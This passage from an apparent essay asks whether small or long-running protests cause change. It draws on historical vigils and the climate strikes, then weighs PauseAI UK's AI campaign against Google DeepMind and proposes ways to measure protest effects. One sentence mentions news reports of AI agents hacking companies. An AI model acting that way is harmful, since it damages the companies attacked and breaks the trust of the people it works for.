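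- In January 2007 a judge acquitted him of breaching the police conditions, which he found unclear and unworkable.

Haw wasn't the only reason for the 2005 restrictions, but the complaints about him and the committee's inquiry are fairly strong evidence that he contributed to them. He won almost no votes and had no effect on the wars, but he helped bring about an Act of Parliament that he opposed and that made protest harder for everybody else. Tucker, for instance, was convicted of demonstrating in the square without permission. Three months after Haw's death, Parliament passed a law that repealed the ban but prohibited certain activities in Parliament Square itself.

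He also became famous. In 2007 the broadcaster Channel 4 gave him an award as the year's most inspiring political figure. After police confiscated Haw's display, the artist Mark Wallinger rebuilt it inside the Tate Britain gallery and won the Turner Prize, the best-known British award for contemporary art. Far more people probably saw pictures of Haw's placards than would have if the police had not taken them.

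### New York's air-raid drills

From 1955 to 1961 the American government held Operation Alert, a yearly civil defence drill for a nuclear attack. New Yorkers had to take shelter when the siren sounded. On 15 June 1955 a group of pacifists, including Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement and A. J. Muste of the War Resisters League, stayed in City Hall Park instead. They argued that going indoors would save nobody from a direct attack and that the only real protection was to get rid of the weapons.

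Police arrested 27 to 29 of the protesters (Pace University's *Anti Civil Defense Drill Protests*). Courts suspended their sentences that year, but protesters spent more than six weeks in jail in later years, including a month for the 1957 drill (Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests*).

The protests became large only in 1960, when a group of young mothers started organising. According to PBS, they asked people to come in their best clothes and bring their children, and reduced the message to one belief, that peace was the only defence against nuclear war. The clothes and children conveyed what Charles Tilly called worthiness, and the single message conveyed unity. Estimates of the crowd range from more than 600 (PeaceVoice) to 1,000 (Pace University).

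Police arrested 26 people, about as many as in 1955. There were many more protesters this time, so each had only about a 3 or 4 percent chance of arrest, which presumably made the next protest easier to join. The Village Voice's *Norman Mailer Wouldn’t Duck and Cover* (1960) reported a second demonstration against the arrests, held outside the women's jail. At the last drill, in 1961, the crowd in the park was almost 2,000 according to Marquette University and 2,500 according to PBS.

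Ammon Hennacy, in *How We Defeated Compulsory Air Raid Drills in New York City*, credits the end of the drills to the people who refused to take cover, including himself. He may be partly right, because the protests were growing fast and had spread to other states by 1961. But Operation Alert was a national programme, and the Kennedy administration was shifting its focus to fallout shelters at the time. The drills also ended in places where refusing had caused no trouble. According to a 1955 document in the Civil Rights Movement Archive, civil defence officials in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia ignored the people who wouldn't take cover.

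This is still the case in which protesters most plausibly got what they asked for, at least about the drills. By then, though, the protest was about 20 times the upper limit for a small protest. The original few dozen pacifists gave the mothers a date, a place and a law to break. New York's decision to arrest them also helped, since breaking a rule without being punished attracts little news coverage.

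### Fort Detrick, and the story about Dr Spock

In 1959 a Quaker, Larry Scott, led a group of activists in a vigil at Fort Detrick in Maryland to get the US Army to stop developing biological weapons there. The group moved to Washington in 1961, and in November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons.

The vigil had been over for eight years by that time, and there are better explanations. Scientists were lobbying against the programme, and the death of thousands of sheep near a chemical weapons testing ground in Utah had alarmed the public. Officials also doubted that germ weapons were much use to a country with nuclear ones. The vigil seems to have been more useful for forming a group than for influencing the army. Its more traceable result is the Washington Peace Center, which grew out of Scott's group and ran from 1963 until 2020.

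The American writer Rebecca Solnit tells a story from the same period that organisers of small protests like to repeat. A member of Women Strike for Peace, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, felt foolish and useless while picketing the Kennedy White House in the rain. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous paediatrician and by then a leading peace campaigner, say that his turning point was seeing a small group of women protesting in the rain outside the White House. He had decided that if they cared so much, he ought to think about the issue himself.

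The story is plausible, but it has passed through at least two people's memories and its details are uncertain. Well over a thousand women joined a well-known Women Strike for Peace picket at the White House in the rain on 15 January 1962. Kennedy told reporters that day that he had seen them and that there were a great many. If Spock was thinking of the same picket, it was not small. In the spring of 1962 he appeared in a newspaper advertisement for SANE, an anti-nuclear group, and gave as his reason the harm that further nuclear tests would do to children.

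A person can give one reason in public and also have been moved by something they didn't mention, so this doesn't disprove the story, but it does make the story a poor basis for planning. Even if it happened exactly as Solnit tells it, somebody like Spock has to pass by, be undecided and be willing to act. An organiser can improve the odds by choosing a place where influential people walk past, as the hunger strikers at AI companies did, but can't do much about whether those people are undecided or willing to act.

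### Greenham Common and Faslane

In September 1981 about three dozen women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England where NATO planned to put American nuclear cruise missiles. They asked for a public debate about the plan. When they didn't get one, they set up camp, and women stayed there in changing numbers until 2000. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the base, but the missiles still arrived in November 1983.

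In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished that class of missile, and by 1991 the last ones had left Greenham. People still argue about who deserves the credit. Supporters of the camp say that the peace movement made the missiles a political burden for Western governments and created the mood in which a treaty was possible. Others reply that NATO got the treaty by ignoring the protesters, and that the Soviet Union agreed to give up its missiles only because NATO had deployed its own and because Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending.

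The historian Lawrence Wittner wrote a long history of the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, using government files and interviews with former officials. He found that officials who dismissed protesters in public often worried about them in private, and sometimes adjusted policy to calm public opinion. For example, he sees Reagan's "zero option", an offer to cancel new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, as partly a response to protest in Europe. The 1987 INF Treaty was essentially the same bargain.

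Wittner's evidence is better than timing alone because it includes what officials were telling one another. But a historian who searches the files for mentions of protest will find them, and may not notice the meetings where nobody thought about it. Wittner was also studying a movement of millions. When Reagan made the zero option offer in November 1981, the Greenham camp was about two months old and little known. The marches in Bonn and London the month before, which drew hundreds of thousands, are a far more likely influence.

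The Faslane peace camp in Scotland has stood since 1982 outside the naval base that is home to Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, and the submarines are still there. Greenham's missiles were removed, but it is hard to explain the difference by the protesters' persistence, since the Faslane camp has lasted longer. The 1987 treaty covered missiles launched from the ground, such as those at Greenham, and left out those on submarines, so negotiators in Washington and Moscow decided which site would lose its weapons. The Greenham women may have contributed to the public pressure behind the negotiations, but it would be hard to show that the treaty needed their camp.

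### Why Greta Thunberg's strike spread

On 20 August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She wanted Sweden to cut its emissions in line with the Paris climate agreement, and planned to continue until the general election three weeks later. Others joined her from the second day. After the election she kept striking on Fridays, and by March 2019 more than a million people had taken part in school strikes around the world. No other protest described here grew from one person to a mass movement within a year.

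Much of what followed is easier to link to her than the treaty is to Greenham, because the strikers copied her method and said so. It is harder to tell whether the strikes cut emissions.

The most important difference between her strike and other vigils is probably that anybody at school could copy it the next Friday without money, a permit or an organisation. One pupil in a small town could strike alone, whereas a peace camp needs people willing to live in a tent. Missing school also broke a rule that every reader understood, and adults who told the strikers to go back to class kept the story in the news.

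She also had help from the start. She had met climate activists after winning a newspaper's writing competition, and one of them had suggested some kind of school strike. The founder of a climate social network posted about her on the first day. Her mother was a well-known opera singer in Sweden, which probably helped. The timing was good, after a summer of heat and forest fires and just before an election. Most people already accepted that climate change was a problem, so many had what Granovetter would call low thresholds and needed only an easy way to join in.

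It's impossible to know how much each of these mattered, because nobody has collected the cases of teenagers who sat alone outside a parliament and went unnoticed. The AI groups have some of the same advantages, notably a subject that is constantly in the news. Irreplaceable's walkout of October 2026 also took a form that people could copy in any city or college. But people who walk out to freeze AI have to explain their demand first, while pupils who miss lessons for the climate are asking for something most politicians say they want.

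### What the years add

Reporters and allies can easily find a protest that stays in one place. The Thomases met at the vigils in Lafayette Square, and because tourists passed all day, they printed their leaflets in five foreign languages. On the day Trump gave his order, an Associated Press photographer found Melaku-Bello at his post. A group that pickets once a month would have been harder to photograph. But people also stop noticing something that is always there, and Trump's remark suggests this can happen even to people very close by.

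Long protests also produce law, because they last until the authorities try to remove them. The results are mixed. By 1988 Thomas had been tried in the federal court in Washington at least a dozen times, and that year he and Ellen Thomas each got 30 days in prison for camping in the park (The Washington Post's *LAFAYETTE SQUARE CAMPERS SENTENCED* (1988)). Participants in the vigil sued the government, but in *Thomas v. United States*, Judge Oberdorfer (1988) upheld the park's rules, which banned camping and required protesters to stay within three feet of their signs. He dismissed the suits, though he took the complaint that the rules were vague more seriously.

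Zangas says instead that a local judge gave the vigil the right to stay as long as someone was always there. That condition looks very much like the federal rules that Oberdorfer upheld. The protesters did get a clearer idea of what they could keep beside them. After years of arrests and letters, officials had told Picciotto that she could have rainwear, an umbrella, some leaflets and a couple of thermoses. Clear rules must have helped the vigil last, but they also made it fragile. In 2013 police took it down after a volunteer left it unattended for a short time, though they returned everything the same day.

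The Greenham women did better in court. In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned convictions for trespassing on the base because the byelaws had ignored local people's rights over the common. The decision helped anyone facing a badly drafted byelaw but did not concern missiles.

A long protest may be most useful for keeping a group together when few other people care. The pacifists in City Hall Park protested for years with little result before the mothers arrived. Scott's group lasted nearly 60 years after its vigil ended. If press interest in AI fades, a weekly protest might keep a core of volunteers together until that interest returns, and the Hong Kong experiment suggests that their friendships would matter more than the signs. But the protest could also keep them busy with something that doesn't work when they might otherwise have tried a petition.

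Long vigils tend to take on more causes over the years. Haw first protested against sanctions and later against two wars. Deseret News reports that when officers cleared Lafayette Park, the signs there included Palestinian flags and posters about Gaza. The correspondent who complained to Trump used this kind of change to attack the vigil as anti-American. Volunteers who keep a vigil for decades will want to protest against whatever is happening at the time, but the Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment responded better to protesters who agreed on one message.

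People who keep a vigil for years also give up a lot for it. Haw left his wife and seven children to begin his protest, and the couple later divorced. Keeping one person in Lafayette Park for 44 years took about 386,000 hours, the same as about 4,300 three-hour pickets of 30 people. If PauseAI UK's core of about 20 volunteers tried to keep one person outside an AI company day and night, each would have to give more than eight hours a week. Joseph Miller counts anyone who gives more than three hours a month as part of the core.

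A vigil doesn't have to be continuous, though. The Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, whose children disappeared under Argentina's military dictatorship, have gathered in the same square in Buenos Aires every Thursday since 1977. Four people standing outside an AI company for two hours a week would use about 400 volunteer hours a year, the same as four or five ordinary pickets. Staff who come in on that day would come to recognize them. If many employees are in the office only about a quarter of the time, as at Anthropic, the four would do better to change the day every few weeks, though this would make them a little harder for reporters to find.

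## How to judge whether a small protest caused anything

An opinion poll would have to be impossibly large to show whether four people who stand outside an AI company every week have changed anyone's mind.

### Why a poll can't find the effect

Suppose researchers ask people in two similar cities whether they support a pause, after a picket in only one of them. Even if the picket did nothing, luck would make the two results differ a little, because each poll reaches different people. The polls have to be big enough for a real difference to stand out from luck. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of spotting the effect if it exists, which they call 80 percent power. The usual rule is:

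people in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who support a pause and d is the difference the researchers hope to detect. The 16 is rounded and reflects the 5 percent and 80 percent limits. If about half of people support a pause, p × (1 − p) is about 0.25, so the numerator is about 16 × 0.25, or 4.

- For a shift of one percentage point, d is 0.01, and 4 ÷ 0.0001 gives 40,000 people in each group.
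- For a shift of 0.01 points, d is 0.0001, and 4 ÷ 0.00000001 gives 400 million people in each group, nearly six times the population of Britain.

Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a difference of about six points. In the very generous example given earlier, a newspaper report of one picket won over 700 people in a city of a million, or 0.07 points. Detecting a change that small would take about eight million people in each poll.

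Surveying the same people before and after the picket reduces the sample needed, because people differ from one another more than they change. But even if their answers are very stable, the sample falls only to about a fifth, so detecting a shift of 0.01 percentage points would still take some 80 million people in each group.

Researchers could also compare people who had walked past a picket with people who had not. To detect a two-point shift in support among passers-by, they would need to question 10,000 people in each group. If about 2,500 people notice each protest, as one attendee's guess for San Francisco implies, surveying 10,000 passers-by would take four protests if everyone answered, and 40 if one in ten did.

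A poll that finds no change is very weak evidence that a picket failed. A three-point rise isn't good evidence that it worked either, since chance or the week's news could easily produce one.

### The protests nobody remembers

Organisers often answer doubts by citing small protests that grew, such as Greta Thunberg's. This is survivorship bias, which means judging a method only by the cases that lasted long enough for people to hear of them. The Crowd Counting Consortium found nearly 60,000 American protests in four years. If about 80 percent of them were small, then five small protests that led to something big would be about one in 10,000 of the roughly 48,000 small ones.

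The two-person protest outside DeepMind in 2023 has the same problem. A newspaper reported it three years later because Joseph Miller, one of the two, was by then running a newsworthy group. If he and Alistair Stewart had given up that summer, nobody would now cite their protest, even as a failure.

A better test would start from a list of protests compiled before anyone knew the results, such as PauseAI's list of fourteen in 2023. A researcher could check whether each of the fourteen places had an active group three years later, and compare them with similar cities where nobody protested. The comparison would be rough, because people protest where supporters already live, but it would include the protests that failed.

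### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused a single event. The researcher lists the rival explanations, states what each one predicts, and looks for evidence that only one of them predicts. Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a prediction that must hold if an explanation is to survive, and "smoking gun" for evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation.

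Most of the evidence that campaigners offer is of the first kind. Suppose someone thinks a letter has a 10 percent chance of making a company change a policy. In 1,000 such cases, the letter would cause a change in 100. If 60 percent of the other 900 companies were going to change the policy anyway, it would also change in 540 of those cases. Learning that the change came after the letter should therefore raise the estimated chance that the letter caused it only to 16 percent (100 out of 640).

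An internal message saying that the letter had settled the matter would be much better evidence. If such a message turned up in 20 of the 100 cases and only two of the 900, it would raise the estimate to about 91 percent. Such messages are usually hard to get, though, and not finding one proves little, because most decisions leave no record that clear.

### The DeepMind letter

The best AI case for this method began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that campaigners said it had promised at the Seoul summit. According to PauseAI (2025), Google published a short description of the model a month later, under pressure, that didn't mention outside testing. When Fortune asked whether governments had been involved in testing the model, Google would not answer.

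On 30 June PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office and asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say which government agencies and outside groups are testing each model, and when. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the requests word for word on 29 August.

Sixty-three politicians put their names to it, and PauseAI volunteers had helped to recruit them by emailing their MPs. Only 14 were in the House of Commons, about 2 percent of its members. Another 22, including two bishops, were in the House of Lords, and 27 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

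The letter seems to have led fairly directly to one answer from Google. When TIME reported on the letter, Google told the magazine that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release. Google had refused to tell Fortune even whether governments were involved, so the letter and TIME's questions probably prompted the answer.

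PauseAI UK also points out that the institute got Gemini 3 Pro before its release, a couple of months after the letter. It stops short of saying that the letter was the reason. There are at least four explanations, and each makes different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The letter and its press coverage embarrassed Google | Google decided on early access after 29 August, and staff remember the letter coming up | Access came after the letter, but not when or why Google decided |
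| Google was changing its safety practice anyway | The plans predate the letter, and other policies changed too | Google revised its safety framework in September and announced a partnership with the government in December |
| The government pressed all the companies | Other companies gave similar access at about the same time | A minister declined to say |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro was a one-off lapse | The institute had early access to earlier Google models | The institute has tested advanced models since November 2023 |

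Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that the September revision was the second that year. The first came in February, before the dispute began, so the company was already updating its rules. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the partnership, which includes more research with the UK AI Security Institute, on 10 December. Governments and companies rarely agree partnerships in a few weeks, so talks may well have begun before the letter. The testing date in the last row comes from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

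The third explanation would be easy to check if the government would help. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google. The government replied that it doesn't give "a running commentary" on which models are being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If companies that had received no such letter had made the same change that autumn, the letter would be a much less likely cause.

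The letter may have helped, but the public evidence can't show whether it did. It would help most to know when Google decided to give the institute Gemini 3 Pro. If Google decided before 29 August, the letter could not have been a cause, though the June protest could. The letter would remain a possible cause if the decision came soon after that date.

### The Westminster Hall debate

On 10 December 2025, the day of Google's announcement, MPs debated AI safety for 90 minutes in Westminster Hall. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, supports much of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare, and urged MPs to read the group's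 briefing.

The MP's thanks are strong evidence that PauseAI helped with the debate, since an MP would be unlikely to thank a group that had done nothing. But they don't show that the protest mattered, and no speaker mentioned the protest or the letter. PauseAI UK says that "several" MPs who signed the letter later spoke in the debate, but only Mohamed and Ben Lake did.

Mohamed's complaint that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies" is weak evidence that the protest influenced him, even though the slogan in June had been that AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops. Campaigners for AI regulation often make the comparison, and Mohamed probably got it from PauseAI's notes, which Miller believes he used. If lobbying worked, we would expect him to use the phrase whether or not anyone had protested outside DeepMind.

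The debate also shows how little a group controls once it has an MP's attention. Miller believes Shockat Adam, another independent MP, used the group's notes too. Yet Adam told the chamber that the question about AI was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make it safe. Lake came closer to PauseAI's position by calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. Others talked about fake images, chatbots and novelists' copyright, and the minister wouldn't commit to a bill.

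MPs might have held a similar debate even without PauseAI. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed people from ControlAI, another campaign group, in the public gallery. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), so interest in the subject went well beyond PauseAI's allies.

### Separating the protest from the lobbying and press work

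PauseAI UK did at least four things in this campaign. It held a protest, recruited signatures, took the story to a journalist and briefed MPs. The last three each had a visible result. The signatures gave TIME its story, and Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) put the lawmakers in the headline. The briefing led Mohamed to thank the group.

The protest's contribution is harder to find. Its three requests were the same as the letter's, but that shows only that one group wrote both. None of the six signatories whom PauseAI UK quotes on the letter's page mentions the protest. It could still have helped indirectly by persuading volunteers to email their MPs. But about 60 of them had come to London for a training conference just before the protest, and the conference alone could have persuaded them.

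PauseAI UK could settle part of this by asking the volunteers who emailed their MPs whether they had been at the protest, and whether they would have written without it. It could also check its records for when it first had the idea of a letter. If organisers had already planned the letter in May, the protest is less likely to have led to it. If the idea came up in conversation among protesters on 30 June, the protest deserves more credit than the public evidence supports.

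On the public evidence, the lobbying probably helped bring about the debate. The protest probably added something smaller, and may have added nothing.

### The surge of September 2026

Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026. News reports had described AI agents hacking companies, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and told the public that AI researchers believed the technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miller told Foot that everything had changed in a week and that "suddenly the message clicks". The number seems to come from the campaign, and signing up may have required only an email address.

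Three years of small protests could have caused the surge, given it somewhere to go, or done neither.

If the protests caused the sign-ups, sign-ups per head should be highest where PauseAI had protested most, and many recruits should remember a protest or know somebody who went to one. The protests are unlikely to be the main cause, because PauseAI UK had only about 100 people who turned up fairly reliably. To produce even 20,000 sign-ups by word of mouth, each of them would have had to bring in 200 people, most of them within a fortnight. The timing of the sign-ups also fits the news far better than it fits any protest, and Coxon doesn't appear to have said that the protests influenced him.

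**The pickets may have given worried people a group to join.** If so, people should have signed up because of the news but chosen PauseAI because it already existed and they could find it. Months earlier, in a strategy published after the February march, the group predicted that its name and place in search results would bring in people worried by AI progress. That prediction is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, but it concerned the group's name and website, and the pickets may have done little for either.

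**If the protests did neither,** groups that never protest should have grown just as fast, and PauseAI should have gained as many people in countries where it had hardly protested. One simple check would be to compare PauseAI's growth with ControlAI's sign-ups over the same fortnight, though the two groups ask for different things.

The second explanation fits best. The first protest may deserve some credit for the group's existence, but that doesn't mean a 40th or 50th picket added anything. Another group could also have recruited the same people, perhaps a few weeks later.

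The number of sign-ups doesn't show how many people will become active. The November march drew hundreds by most accounts. If 400 people came, and all of them had joined in September, they would be 2 percent of the 20,000 sign-ups. The true share is probably lower, because some marchers were already regulars.

### What the whole effort might be worth

If nobody can measure the effect of protest directly, a funder can still guess at it. The commenter who questioned PauseAI UK's growth figures did this for the group's scenario of a million people marching in Westminster, which ends with the prime minister opening talks on a global pause. He multiplied three guesses:

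1. a 0.5 chance that attendance keeps doubling every seven months;
2. a 0.1 chance of a "warning shot", a disaster large enough to multiply turnout about a hundredfold;
3. a 0.1 chance that the government then does something because of the protest.

The result is 0.005. Miller objected that the second and third guesses aren't independent. A government that has just seen an AI disaster is much more likely to act than in an ordinary year, so the third guess has to be the chance that it acts after a disaster. He called that chance "fairly high", without giving a number, and put the chance of a warning shot at 0.3.

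The commenter said the calculation should also include how likely such a march would be without PauseAI and how much influence Britain would have over a treaty, but he didn't estimate either. The table assumes a 50 percent chance that the march would not happen without the group and a 10 percent chance that British talks lead to a treaty. Both values are invented, and together they divide every result by 20. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, so the table uses £300,000 for the three years to early 2029, when the commenter's scenario ends.

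| Guesses | Chance of the scenario | After the two further factors | Cost of each percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptic: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.005% | £60 million |
| The commenter: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.025% | £12 million |
| Miller's warning shot: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.075% | £4 million |
| The same, with "fairly high" read as 0.5 | 7.5% | 0.375% | £800,000 |

The cost differs 75-fold between the top row and the bottom, although none of the guesses is absurd. Someone who believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might think even £60 million a bargain for one percentage point, while someone who thinks a pause would do harm would pay nothing. The estimate still helps show which guesses matter. Changing the guess about how the government would react after a disaster changes the cost fivefold, more than Miller's correction to the chance of a disaster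 does.

These figures don't show what a single picket is worth. The £100,000 also pays for conferences and lobbying, and it doesn't include the volunteers' time. The table also leaves out smaller successes, such as a law on safety testing.

#### Social Change Lab's figures

Social Change Lab has tried to make the same estimate for an existing movement. Its early research suggested that Extinction Rebellion in Britain may have prevented 16 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for every pound it spent, 12 times as much as the Clean Air Task Force, a highly rated climate charity. Its later report gave a median of 8 tonnes per pound, with a range from 0.1 to 71, and called this its most uncertain finding. James Ozden, one of its two researchers at the time, had previously worked on strategy for Extinction Rebellion, so he had some reason to hope for a high figure.

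A critic objected that the group had graded the evidence for a claim by how many studies supported it, with seven or more counting as strong. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, the critic pointed out, about 50 would find an effect by chance, and those 50 would count as strong evidence under this method. Ozden replied that the report had explained the method badly, and that the group had looked for studies on both sides. On voting, for instance, four of five sound studies had found clear positive effects and the fifth had found them in some settings, which he thought was very unlikely to happen by chance. His argument is less convincing if other studies found nothing and were never published, which is also a concern with the rainfall studies.

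The critic's other objection, that the later report chose cases by their success, matters more for small protests. The report deliberately covered unusually influential movements, mostly with at least 1,000 active participants. Ozden said the group had not left out any study for finding no effect, and that academics tend to study large, well-known movements. That is a fair defence of the report, which says that most protest movements achieve little. But we can't estimate the effect of a 30-person picket by scaling down the figure for Extinction Rebellion.

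### Tests that a small group could run

Social Change Lab thinks randomised trials of protest are nearly impossible. That is probably true of a national movement, but a group that pickets one office can choose its dates at random. It could list 40 weekdays, draw 20 by lot, and compare the picket days with the other days. It still couldn't measure effects on opinion, but it could count sign-ups from the area, conversations with staff and local press reports.

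Suppose a city normally gets five sign-ups a day. If a picket doubled that, comparing five picket days with five other days would probably be enough to detect the effect. Detecting a rise to only six a day would take nearly 90 of each, and more in practice because news events also make sign-ups jump.

A randomized test could separate the effect of protest from that of lobbying. PauseAI UK could randomly divide 300 constituencies into three equal groups. In the first, a few volunteers would picket the MP's local office. In the second, the same number would ask the MP for a meeting. In the third, they would do nothing until the test was over. The group would then ask all 300 MPs to sign a letter. Only about 2 percent of MPs signed the DeepMind letter. If picketing raised that to 12 percent, the test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise to only 5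 percent would take nearly 600 constituencies in each group, and Britain has only 650. The September recruits make such a test more practical than a year earlier, since 20,000 people spread evenly would be about 30 in each constituency.

Asking recruits what brought them is even easier. The sign-up form could ask this as an open question, then ask whether the person had ever seen or read about a PauseAI protest. The group should ask when people sign up, because a year later they may remember whichever reason makes a better story. A random sample of 500 answers would be enough to estimate each percentage to within about four points.

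Interviews with legislators' aides and lab staff could uncover decisions that left no public record. The interviewer shouldn't work for the group, and should ask why the MP signed or why the company changed its policy before mentioning any protest. Interviewing aides whose MPs refused to sign is just as important. If they noticed the protest as often as aides whose MPs signed, noticing it can't explain why some MPs signed and others didn't. Former employees may be freer than current ones to say when Google decided to share Gemini 3 Pro and who first suggested it.

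Before each protest, organisers could publish a dated prediction of what it will achieve. "Two local news reports, 15 sign-ups from this city and one conversation with an employee" is a useful prediction because the protest could fail to achieve it, whereas "more people will be talking about AI" will probably come true anyway. Organisers could also say in advance how many failures in a row would make them try something else.
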